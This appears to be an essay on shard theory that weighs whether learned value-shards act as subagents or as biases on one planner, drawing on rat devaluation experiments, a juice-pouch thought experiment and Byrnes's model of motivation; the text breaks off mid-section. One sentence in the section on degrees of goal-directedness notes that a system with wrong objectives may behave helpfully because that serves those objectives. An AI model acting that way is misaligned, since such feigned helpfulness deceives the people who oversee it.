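# Are shards goal-directed subagents or biases on a shared planner?

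## What shards are and what is in dispute

Shard theory is an account of how people and trained neural networks acquire values by learning from reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in a 2022 essay, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. They argue that this learning produces many separate influences on decisions, which they call shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard operates only in some situations. A short notice of the essay from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) gives the example of a friendship-shard. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke, grow stronger. The next time the friend is nearby, the person feels a pull toward spending time together.

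That pull could be little more than a habit set off by seeing the friend, or it could involve looking ahead, as when the person rearranges a week to be in town when the friend is. Pope and Turner allow for both in their essay, but they deny that shards are full subagents, meaning components with their own goals, beliefs and means of choosing how to reach those goals. Readers have interpreted the theory quite differently, and the differences depend on three ideas from machine learning.

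### Reward, prediction and planning

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, a reward arrives from time to time, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it becomes likelier to repeat whatever came before the reward. The moment of adjustment is a reinforcement event. In the plainest version, called policy gradient, the agent is a neural network that gives each action *a* in a situation *s* a probability π(*a* | *s*), and the algorithm changes the network's weights θ by

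Δθ = α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where *R* is the reward that followed and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more probable, and the reward only scales it. Nothing here requires the network to represent reward, let alone to aim at it. Hence a comparison that Pope drew in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023): reward is the chisel that shapes an agent's values, and the values themselves are about other things. The chisel can be blunt, too. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, imagines a brain that strengthens every computation of the past thirty seconds apart from those already running just before. Such a rule would strengthen a pointless twitch along with the useful reach, and only repetition would sort the two out, since the twitch does not keep leading to reward.

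A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including the results of actions the agent might take. For example, someone who turns away from a cup on a table still expects it to be there, and expects it to fall if a sleeve catches it. Reward comes too seldom to teach all this, so Udell supposes that the most intelligent learners also need self-supervised learning, in which the agent predicts something, such as what lies at the edge of vision, then looks and corrects itself. This matters for shard theory because it produces concepts, such as "juice" or "behind me", that the reward-trained parts of the agent can then attach to.

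A planner uses the world model to predict where several courses of action would lead, compares the predictions and chooses a plan. Programmers sometimes write this search by hand, as DeepMind did in its game-playing system MuZero. A bare policy-gradient network has no built-in search procedure, so if it plans at all, training must have built the planning into the weights, and it is not obvious how. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a claim-by-claim assessment of the theory, argues that it is much easier to see how reward strengthens a local habit than how it would improve a search procedure or select the few outcomes that the search is for. Pope and Turner offer a partial answer for humans, using the example of a baby.

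### The juice pouch

The baby begins with reward circuitry that responds to sugar and a cortex that Pope and Turner assume is more or less randomly wired at first. When some juice reaches the baby's mouth by luck, the reward circuitry fires and strengthens whatever computations had just run. After a few such accidents, the baby has a reflex to grab a juice pouch in front of it and drink. The sight of the pouch triggers the movement without any prediction about juice.

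Meanwhile the baby is acquiring a rudimentary world model. Suppose it represents a juice pouch as behind the baby, within reach but out of sight. The baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. Reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, in a situation where the world model represented the juice as behind the baby. After enough repetitions, the belief that juice is behind it triggers the baby's turn, without the baby having to see the juice first.

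The baby next develops a crude planner. By this time it has learned to predict the effects of its own movements, so reward can strengthen rules that respond to those predictions. In Pope and Turner's example, the rule is to execute motor command 5214 if it is predicted to bring a juice pouch into view. This is still an IF-THEN rule, but its condition is about the future, and it would select a different movement if that movement led to the juice instead. Pope and Turner think ordinary reinforcement can produce such rules because the baby can already predict what motor commands do, which is most of what the rules require.

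The baby has also learned to seek out friendly adults. If juice and a friendly adult are both in the room and the baby keeps turning from one to the other, it gets neither. Learning tends to remove this sort of dithering, and the planner has to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe the process as bidding. When the juice-shard is active, it fires in a way that in the past made the baby more likely to carry out plans leading to juice. In doing so, it bids for plans in which the world model predicts juice, and perhaps against plans in which it predicts none.

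This account is a thought experiment about what reward would strengthen, given some assumptions about the brain, and Pope and Turner offer no measurements of infants to support it. It is useful because it shows how something like planning could develop from reflexes without anyone designing it. The step that most needs more explanation is how a few rules like the one about motor command 5214 lead to a planner that compares whole courses of action.

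### Shard, subshard, context, bid

Pope and Turner define a shard as the contextually activated computations that stem from similar past reinforcement events. The juice-shard, for example, is everything that sugar reward has built into a baby's decision-making that steers it toward juice. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as the rule for grabbing a visible pouch. Udell builds a shard from similar components, but his example uses a lollipop instead of juice. A baby reaches for bright red discs because reaching for them has been rewarded. One day it cries, an adult brings the lollipop close, the reaching rule activates, and the reward strengthens crying and reaching together. Udell describes a typical shard as a long chain of such components.

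The definition specifies where a shard came from and when it is active, but not how it works inside. A grabbing reflex and an elaborate procedure for finding a shop that sells juice would both qualify if the same kind of reward produced them. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives a slightly narrower definition, which also requires the computations to have been useful for reaching reward. That excludes some reinforced computations, such as the accidental twitch. Neither definition requires a shard to plan or rules out planning.

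Context is the set of inputs that determine whether a shard is active. Pope insisted on AXRP that these include a person's own thoughts as well as their surroundings. He imagined a shard that activates when someone is thinking rudely and pushes their next thought in a politer direction, without an onlooker seeing anything. The phrase "contextually activated influence" therefore covers reflection as well as outward actions such as reaching for a biscuit.

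A bid is a shard's push for or against a plan. People also use the word for a push on a single action, and the arithmetic there is simple enough to write down. In the version that *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes for trained networks, each active shard adds a score to the actions it favours, the network sums the scores, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its total:

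P(*a*) ∝ exp(*b*₁(*a*) + *b*₂(*a*) + …)

Suppose the juice-shard adds 2 to the score for reaching for the pouch, a sociable shard adds 1 to the score for turning toward the adult, and all other scores are zero. The baby is then about 2.7 times as likely to reach as to turn. We can compute this ratio without knowing what reaching leads to, whereas a bid on a plan scores the outcome that the world model predicts, so the same shard will favor a different movement as soon as the prediction changes.

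### "Shards are not full subagents"

Pope and Turner write that shards vary in sophistication, from IF-THEN reflexes to reflective planning. To keep readers from picturing a committee of little people in the head, they add that no shard is a separate agent with its own world model and mental workspace, and that most are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees by switching the heating on when the temperature drops, and a bacterium finds food by swimming on while the sugar concentration rises and tumbling when it falls. Both reliably bring about an outcome without considering alternatives or predicting anything.

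This passage does not settle whether shards are subagents. It compares only "most" shards to thermostats, and the interesting ones may be among the rest, since it also puts reflective planners at the top of the range. The word "full" also leaves room for intermediate cases. For example, a shard might have no private world model but be able to query the shared one and direct a search toward juice. It would have a goal and some means of choosing how to pursue it, but no beliefs of its own. Whether to call that a subagent is partly a matter of definition. How much of the searching the shard itself does is a factual question that the passage does not answer.

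Udell, who wrote as a member of the research group around the theory and thanks both Pope and Turner for comments, leaves open whether shards share a world model. He treats shards as circuits within a larger network, which can share the parts that detect features of the world or have separate ones. They have a common world model to the extent that they share those parts; otherwise each shard has its own way of categorising the world, which guides behaviour only while that shard is active. Udell also credits large shards with much more than the essay does, describing them as negotiating with each other and even scheming. In his example, someone turns down a place at a top law school, despite the pay that such a career would bring, because the environment there would feed an egotistical streak. In his account, the person's other shards use their joint control over behaviour to keep the egotistical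 one from being reinforced. *Shard Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, likewise allows that large networks can contain "quite intelligent constituent shards" that play negotiation games.

Pope himself used both descriptions in a single conversation on AXRP. He likened shards to entries in a lookup table and to small classifiers that bias a person's thinking, which is close to the thermostat. He later described parts of a person trying to control a situation to influence which other parts become active, which goes beyond what a thermostat does. When the host, Daniel Filan, pressed him on whether a given shard can both propose plans and judge them, Pope declined to choose, saying that no evidence favoured one framework over another. That was a reasonable answer in 2023, but it leaves the role of shards, the theory's basic unit, unspecified.

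Three positions are available.

*Shards are action biases.* A shard pushes toward fixed actions in the contexts where reward strengthened them, regardless of what the world model predicts they will cause. A juice-shard of this kind makes a baby grab a visible juice pouch even when the baby has just watched someone empty it.

*Shards are biases on a shared planner.* One search process finds and compares plans for the whole agent, and each shard pushes toward certain plans based on their predicted outcomes. The juice-shard, for example, favours plans predicted to end in juice but does not search for them.

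*Some shards are planning shards, and these amount to subagents.* A planning shard itself queries the world model and directs search toward an outcome, if necessary by changing which other shards will be active later. This makes it fair to call the shard a subagent, even if it relies on the rest of the agent for its world model.

An agent could fit more than one of these descriptions, as the baby does when it keeps its grab reflex after learning to plan. The disagreement is over which description fits the shards that most influence a capable agent's behavior.

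The answer affects what we should expect an agent to do, especially in situations its training did not cover. If its shards are action biases, an observer can predict its behaviour from a list of triggers and responses, and the behaviour will continue as long as the trigger is present, even if the consequences change. If they are plan biases, an agent blocked from one route to the juice will usually take another, so the observer needs to know which outcomes the active shards favour and what the world model predicts. An agent with planning shards would also act to shape its own future. Pope's example is a person who keeps Oreos out of the house because the shards active when they think about fitness steer them away from the sight that would activate the Oreo-shard. Taken far enough, this could leave a few planning shards controlling everything the agent does. A participant in a 2026 forum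 thread, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, was still unsure whether the theory is meant to hold after that point or only up to it. The answer also affects how coherent the agent's choices would be. Finding it requires a test of whether a component is goal-directed that does not rely on how natural it is to describe the component as wanting things.

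## Tests for whether a component of a mind is goal-directed

The claim that a shard is a subagent has two parts. The first is that the shard's influence depends on predicted outcomes, so a juice-shard would stop pushing the agent toward a pouch if the agent stopped expecting juice from it. The second is that the shard has its own beliefs, search and memory rather than borrowing them from the rest of the agent. The first part can be true without the second, since a juice-shard might respond to every change in what the agent expects and still have nothing of its own except a preference for juice. Most existing tests look only for sensitivity to outcomes, and the best-developed ones come from experiments on rats.

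### Actions and habits in rats

A habit can look exactly like an action aimed at an outcome. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of a light switch. Someone who can't see well enough to read flicks it to get light, while someone walking into a dark room may flick it just because the room is dark, and may keep doing so for weeks after the switch has broken. Psychologists long disagreed about whether reward only strengthens a trained animal's link between a stimulus and a response, or whether the animal expects the reward and acts to get it. Both theories predict that a rat will press a lever as long as pressing it delivers a reward.

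Adams and Dickinson distinguished between the two accounts in 1981 by making rats averse to a reward they had worked for. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Each rat earned 50 pellets at one pellet per press, then another 50 at about one pellet per nine presses. The experimenters then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. All the rats then got the lever back, but it no longer delivered pellets. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the rats whose pellets had been paired with illness pressed less than the comparison group.

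The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, because nauseating pellets would punish each press, and that could weaken even a habit. To press less without that punishment, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now unpleasant. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a variant that doesn't involve illness. The experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on either the flavour of drink they had worked for or another flavour. After limited training, the mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other. They had drunk as much of each, so general fullness can't explain the difference.

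With more training, the same movement by the same rat can change from a goal-directed action to a habit. Adams (1982) compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. Illness reduced pressing in the 100-pellet rats but not in the 500-pellet rats. Once the lever delivered pellets again, the 500-pellet rats pressed less too, so they had learned to dislike the pellets but had not used that knowledge at the lever. Other details of training also matter. Nelson describes rats that stayed sensitive to the reward's value when reward depended on the number of presses and became insensitive when it depended on elapsed time. Nelson also describes experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats with several responses and rewards to learn stayed sensitive despite long practice.

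Goal-directed control may survive overtraining. When Coutureau and Killcross inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region in the front of the brain, overtrained rats became sensitive to the reward's value again. Nelson takes this to mean that the brain suppresses the rat's knowledge of the outcome but does not lose it. The same could be true of shards. Behaviour shows which component is in control at the moment, but another component that responds to outcomes may be present without affecting behaviour.

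### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The other standard test leaves the reward as good as ever and changes what the action does. The quantity that matters is the contingency, the difference that pressing makes to the chance of a reward:

ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. He set the probability of water separately for each second with a press and each second without one, so a rat could not alter either probability by pressing faster or slower. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual version of the test, called contingency degradation, in which the experimenter starts giving the same reward regardless of what the animal does. This reduces ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities,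 and an animal that keeps track of what its action achieves presses less.

A harsher version of the test makes ΔP negative. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats on two levers until they had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each. A sugar solution then arrived at random, about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. The 120-pellet rats cut back on the lever that delayed the sugar, while the 360-pellet rats kept pressing it.

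Either test can detect a habit in a whole animal, but for a single component such as a shard, changing what an action leads to is the better test. Suppose a juice-shard pushes for plans predicted to end in juice. Emptying the juice pouch changes the prediction, so the push changes too. Making juice nauseating does not change that prediction, since the plan still ends in juice. The person might stop drinking only because the illness weakened the juice-shard, or because another shard pushed against plans predicted to end in nausea. The person could therefore pass the devaluation test while the juice-shard failed it, even though the juice-shard's influence depends on predicted outcomes.

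Evidence from rats suggests that knowing what an action brings is separate from knowing what the outcome is now worth. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues summarise, a single bout of illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had tasted the sugar again afterwards. Rescorla found a reduction without the second taste, so he and Balleine's group disagree about whether it is always necessary. In the Balleine group's own study, 16 thirsty rats performed two actions in sequence for sugar, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, with the order varying between rats. Illness straight after the sugar session reduced the action nearest the reward but not the earlier one. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the earlier action as well. Without that experiment, the earlier action would have looked like a habit.

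So failing a devaluation test does not prove that something is a habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) point out that the field has good criteria for goal-directed control but no comparable way to confirm a habit. They propose also checking that each response follows its own stimulus, as it did in their rats. Results from rats do not always carry over to people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues report one such case in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025).

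### The intentional stance and the causal criterion

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a much more general approach, the intentional stance. It involves treating something as having beliefs and goals, then predicting that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. On this view, being an agent largely consists in being predictable in this way. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if talk of goals is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what a system does, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. This is a reply to the objection that such talk is a handy fiction about what is really a mechanism.

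I think this is more persuasive for whole systems than for their parts.

"The shard wants juice" predicts that the baby will reach for a full pouch, whether the shard is a reflex, a bias on the planner or a subagent. The description is informative only when it also predicts behaviour in situations where those three would produce different behaviour.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds that requirement into its definition of an agent as a system that would follow a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water as well as any valve, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

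Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes where it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters change *q* to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. It should also go left if *q* stays at 0.9 and the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would do neither. The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for instance over repeated trials, or its failure to adapt shows nothing.

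The method can also distinguish an agent's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to reach cheese. The same manipulation could show whether a juice-shard steers toward juice or toward holding the pouch.

Kenton and colleagues' method does not show whether a component has beliefs of its own. They analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic estimates the reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the best estimate. The method counts both as agents, because the critic aims at accurate estimates and the actor at a high score from the critic. But the actor responds to changes in the world only through the critic's estimates. It qualifies as an agent even though it relies on the critic's beliefs, so a further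 test is needed to identify subagents.

### Three changes to a juice pouch

A full juice pouch stands to the baby's left, with nothing to the right. Three candidate juice-shards add to the score of each action *a*:

- An action bias adds 2 to 'reach left' whenever a pouch is in view.
- A plan bias adds 2 × P(juice | *a*), where the probability comes from the shared world model.
- A subagent adds 2 × P′(juice | *a*), where P′ comes from its own private model. It also does its own search for ways to get juice.

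To keep the numbers simple, assume every model assigns probability 1 to the juice's actual location. Each shard then adds 2 to the score for reaching left. If nothing else affects the choice, the exponential rule for combining scores makes the baby *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely to reach left as right. Since this ratio is the same for each shard, watching the baby in this situation can't reveal which one it has, however long we watch.

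| Situation | Action bias (left, right) | Plan bias (left, right) | Subagent (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pouch on the left | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Someone empties the pouch in plain sight | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Someone moves the full pouch to the right in plain sight | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Pouch still on the left, but the shared world model falsely places it on the right | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

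When someone empties the pouch, the shared world model is updated to predict that reaching left will no longer bring juice, and the plan bias drops to zero. So does the subagent's contribution, since its private model is updated on the same evidence. The action bias still adds 2 because a pouch is still in view.

Moving the pouch gives a similar result, but a baby with a second reflex, for pouches on the right, would also reach the correct way. The new position therefore has to be one where reaching has never earned a reward. Maze experiments have used the same idea to distinguish a rat that has learned a particular turn from one that has learned where the food is. But *Place vs. Response Learning* notes that experimenters can add outcome devaluation to these mazes to check whether the running is goal-directed, instead of assuming it from the route.

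Only the false belief separates the plan bias from the subagent. The plan bias depends on the shared model, so it now favours reaching right, where there is nothing, while the subagent still favours reaching left. The subagent and the action bias give the same numbers on this test, so an experimenter also needs one of the other changes to tell those two apart.

The experimenter has to change the shared model from the inside and leave everything else alone, because fooling the baby with a trick pouch would mislead the private model too. Researchers can't do this in a baby, but it is more feasible in an artificial network, where they can alter internal activity directly. The test can still give the wrong result. An edit to perceptual features that both models use would make a subagent look like a plan bias. If the shared model stores the pouch's position in several places and the edit misses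 some, a plan bias will look partly like a subagent.

Some shards might rely on both models. If a shard gives its private model weight λ and the shared model weight 1 − λ, then under the false belief it adds 2λ to the score for reaching left and 2(1 − λ) to the score for reaching right. If it added 0.5 to left and 1.5 to right, λ would be 0.25.

The false-belief test shows only whether the shard has its own beliefs. A shard that searches for routes to juice using the shared world model would produce the same numbers as a plan bias. To detect this search, an experimenter could block the shared planner from generating plans that involve the kitchen, where there is more juice, and see whether a kitchen plan still appears when the juice-shard is active. To test for separate memory, the experimenter could clear the agent's shared workspace when the agent is halfway to the kitchen and see whether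 it resumes its pursuit of juice.

### A thermostat, a bacterium, a habit and a chess engine

Thermostats fail the test of sensitivity to outcomes. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room is too cold, making it colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent under their definition. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose weights are frozen. A grab reflex can therefore look purposeful because reward selected it for getting juice. But a network with frozen weights could still contain a plan bias, because the network can represent new facts about its surroundings as it runs, and the plan bias would respond to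 them without further training.

The bacterium is much like the thermostat, with natural selection in place of the designers. It has a very small memory, enough to tell whether the sugar concentration is rising. But a useless chemical that triggered the same receptors would attract it just as sugar does.

A habit is by definition not goal-directed, but it can be complicated, so complicated behaviour is weak evidence of planning. Nelson recounts a diary entry by someone who set out to fetch the car, walked through the back porch and ended up in boots and a gardening jacket. Each step fitted the next, but none of them served the person's purpose.

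A chess engine searches through possible moves, and its evaluation function scores how good each resulting position looks. The function's effect on the next move depends entirely on the positions the search predicts. If the engine's model of how knights move changes, the search reaches different positions, so the same function favours different moves. If the engine starts from the wrong board, the function scores the positions reached from that board. The function has no board, search or memory of its own. It is a clear case of a plan bias, and it shows that a component can shape every choice a planner makes without being a subagent.

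The function resembles a habit in one way. Suppose it gives extra points for a rook on an open file because that usually helps to win. If a rule change made open files useless, the function would still award the points. It responds to predictions about where the rook will be, but not to whether being there still helps to win. A claim that the function is goal-directed therefore has to specify the goal.

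### Whether goal-directedness is only a description

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in an existing behavioural measure, and argues that researchers who look inside a system instead have trouble deciding where goal-directedness begins and ends. They also have to probe for objectives that nobody has specified.

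*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats a system as an agent if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and choices in a decision problem where the true state of the world is partly hidden. This definition leaves so much freedom in choosing an interpretation that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as acting on its surroundings. If meeting it were enough to be goal-directed, calling a shard goal-directed would tell us very little about the shard.

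The pouch test requires less than a full account of a system's goals. The experimenter names a candidate outcome, juice, and measures whether the shard's push changes when the prediction of juice changes. A component with no outputs has no push to measure. People who disagree about whether to call the shard an agent can still agree on every number in the table. The objection still has some force against the choice of outcome, since juice, sweetness and a full stomach usually occur together. Experiments can separate these one at a time, for example with a sweet drink that isn't juice, but they can't rule out every conceivable alternative.

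The choice of boundary is also partly arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues say that the actor and critic are accurately described as two agents in a detailed model and as one in a coarser model. They also assume that decisions made independently belong to separate agents, because they see no experiment that could distinguish one agent making independent decisions from several agents. Shard theory has the same problem if someone can redraw a shard's boundary to include part of the world model. The remedy is to set the boundary before the experiment and keep it when interpreting the result.

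Goal-directedness comes in degrees, but this is less of a problem. The rats with spoiled pellets pressed less, and the size of the drop measures how sensitive they were to the outcome. Sensitivity to outcomes and ownership of beliefs can vary separately. The chess engine's evaluation function, for example, is highly sensitive to outcomes but has no beliefs of its own. Observers cannot infer the degree of either from successful behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a related point about alignment, that a system with the wrong objectives may still behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives.

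## Shards as biases on one shared planner

An agent can pursue both juice and company with a single planner if two shards influence that planner. On this reading, a shard only changes which options the planner considers or how highly it rates them.

Pope and Turner's account of bidding suggests that shards bias a shared planner. If remembering drinking juice tended to make a baby's planner settle on a plan that led to juice, sugar reward would strengthen whatever had brought up the memory. The juice-shard would then come to bring up the memory at the right moments. The shard doesn't have to work out why this helps. Its response is trained, much like the grab reflex, but acts on the baby's thoughts instead of its arm.

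Suppose that drawing the planner's attention to a half-hidden pouch would also lead to juice, but the baby has never happened to do it. On this view, the juice-shard should be no more likely to do this than anything else at random. But a shard that searched for ways to influence the planner could find this new method as soon as the world model predicted that it would work.

In a footnote to their essay, Pope and Turner describe planning as a greedy search guided by the outputs of shards. A greedy search builds a plan one step at a time, taking whichever next step looks best and never going back. The shards' outputs determine what looks best, so they strongly influence where the search goes, but the planner generates each step, predicts its result and moves on to another. Pope's remarks on AXRP are consistent with this account. He described values as an ongoing process that pushes a person's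 current thoughts in one direction or another, and contrasted shards with a stored standard that accurately sorts good outcomes from bad ones.

The best argument for this reading is that training would have to build only one search procedure into the network's weights, rather than one for every shard. It is already hard to explain how reward could build even one. A shard that only influences a search could develop the way a reflex does, from actions that happened to be rewarded. However, shard theory does not specify what form a shard's bid takes, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines the bids.

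### Where a bias can act

An action bias affects what the agent does without going through the planner. A proposal bias affects which thoughts and plans come to mind. A scoring bias affects how the planner rates the plans it considers. When the rating depends on a plan's predicted outcome, a scoring bias is what earlier sections called a plan bias. A proposal bias need not depend on predictions. For example, the juice memory might come up every afternoon only because it came up on many earlier afternoons.

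Pope made a similar distinction on AXRP between the plans people generate and the preferences they use to compare them. When people think about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they first imagine firefighters rescuing her. They don't imagine the building exploding and throwing her body clear, although that would also get her out. Most people would reject that plan if they considered it, but they rarely have to because they don't think of it.

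His other example involves a prediction rather than a decision. When people try to predict how beetles will evolve in an experiment that penalises any group whose population grows too large, they tend to think first of beetles nobly limiting their own breeding, which is wrong as evolutionary biology. Here a preference about how creatures ought to behave has influenced a prediction. This complicates any clean separation between shards and the world model, since the same influence could affect the predictions that the planner relies on.

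Filan objected that what comes to mind also depends on what a person has done before and what would be easy, and that much of this has little to do with values. Pope answered that the influences people call values are mainly those that they and the people around them endorse. For example, someone who wants to remain a good person may not mind if a pill makes them better at programming in JavaScript than in Python. This is a reasonable way to decide which influences to call values, but it doesn't help identify shards, which can include habits of thought that their owner dislikes.

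The same component can sometimes both score and propose. Pope described training a small classifier on a language model's internal activity to recognise positive sentiment. Researchers can use the classifier to score text, and they can also make the model write more positively by adjusting its internal activity in whatever direction raises the score. Similarly, the planner could draw up a rough plan, and a shard's rating could indicate both whether to keep the plan and how to change it.

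### Two plans and a third that may not come up

A pouch of juice and a friendly adult are at opposite ends of a room. The baby can grab the pouch and drink (plan A) or crawl to the adult and play (plan B). It could also crawl to the adult and point at the pouch, in which case the adult will probably fetch it and stay (plan C). The planner rates each plan by

score = *w*ⱼ · P(juice | plan) + *w*ₐ · P(adult company | plan)

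where *w*ⱼ and *w*ₐ are the weights of the juice-shard and the sociable shard. These weights depend on context. They are 2 and 1 when juice is in view, and 1 and 2 when the adult is.

| Plan | P(juice) | P(company) | Score with juice in view | Score with adult in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: grab the pouch | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| B: play with the adult | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C: point at the pouch | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

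If the baby thinks only of A and B, it chooses A while looking at the juice and B while looking at the adult, so it might change course every time it turns its head. The baby can choose plan C only if some process proposes it, but once proposed, C beats both A and B in either context. That would change only if the juice-shard had more than three times the weight of the sociable shard, or the sociable shard had more than five times the weight of the juice-shard.

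A greedy search could easily miss the plan that involves pointing. Suppose the baby is looking at the juice and the planner is comparing first steps. Crawling toward the adult is the first step of both B and C, but so far the baby has only played when it got there. The planner therefore rates crawling at 1.2 and reaching for the pouch at 1.9. The baby reaches for the pouch, and the planner never evaluates pointing.

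Now suppose that, with juice in view, C comes to mind one time in ten. The baby chooses A the other nine times, so it gets juice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88 and company with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. If C comes to mind half the time instead, these probabilities become 0.80 and 0.40. The baby gets company much more often, even though neither shard's weight nor any plan's score has changed.

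An action bias would change the result differently. For example, a grab reflex that added 0.5 to plan A's score whenever a pouch was in view would raise that score to 2.4, enough to beat plan C.

The baby in this room would stop going back and forth if it thought of a better plan, so its behaviour doesn't show that its shards conflict too much to produce sensible behaviour. Weights that change with context can, however, leave an agent open to exploitation.

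### Habits that choose goals and options

Psychologists have studied a closely related question, how habits and planning combine in people. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a habit system that stores the average reward each action has brought and favours the actions with high averages. This takes little computation, but when circumstances change, the stored values don't change until the person has experienced the results. Planning can respond to the change at once, but it takes much more computation.

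In one common view, habit and planning compete for control. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes a version in which the less uncertain system takes control. That tends to be the planner early in training and the habit system later, which would fit the rats that stopped adjusting to spoiled pellets after long practice. If this view were complete, a habit-like shard would temporarily replace the planner instead of biasing it. The paper also notes that other researchers place habit and planning on a continuum or in a hierarchy, and a hierarchy is much closer to what the shared-planner reading needs.

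In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris propose that habit selects a goal and planning works out how to achieve it. Someone who comes home tired might out of habit adopt the goal of getting a snack, yet plan intelligently around a locked kitchen door. A shard of this kind would rigidly trigger the goal of getting juice in certain situations, while the planner would adapt how to get it to the circumstances.

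It would also behave differently from the shards in the table. Suppose the sight of juice makes the baby adopt juice as its only goal. The planner then compares the plans only by their chance of juice, and chooses A (0.9) over C (0.7). When the adult is in view and company becomes the goal, the planner chooses B (0.8) over C (0.7). So this baby never chooses C, even if it always considers C. An experimenter could therefore distinguish shards that add to a common score from shards that take turns setting the goal by offering a good compromise and making sure that the agent had considered it.

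Habit may also affect which options a person considers. *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) reports eight experiments that tested this, some on food choices and others on associations that participants had just learned. An option's general value mostly determined whether it came to mind, and its value for the task at hand guided the choice among the options that did. Options with a high general value kept coming to mind even when they didn't suit the task. Similarly, someone looking for a snack that won't stain a white shirt might still think of cherries first.

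That is good evidence for separating proposal from scoring, and it suggests that the two can respond differently to changed circumstances. A person may propose options based on old rewards but choose among them based on current predictions, so testing only the final choice could miss a habit that had restricted the options. The experiments do not show whether one learned component handles both proposal and scoring or whether each has its own.

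Even habits that act directly on behaviour may come in more than one form. A practised routine could be a set of actions that each have a high stored value, or a ready-made sequence that the planner selects as a unit because of where it leads. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the person continues through the routine without reconsidering. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, designed two experiments to separate them and found that people use both. Some apparent action biases may therefore be choices the planner made a few steps earlier.

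### Byrnes's single stream of thought

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that resemble brains, describes a mind with one planner in much more detail in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, which he last revised in June 2026. He presents this account as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

In his model, a "Thought Generator", roughly the cortex, produces one thought at a time, such as a plan, a memory or a tune. Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, each estimate one thing about the thought. For example, the thought of eating candy leads one assessor to predict a sweet taste. A mostly innate system in the hypothalamus and brainstem combines these estimates with signals such as pain and hunger to produce a valence, an overall rating of the thought as good or bad. A thought with a high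 valence persists and can start to control behaviour, while one with a low valence disappears and the Thought Generator produces another.

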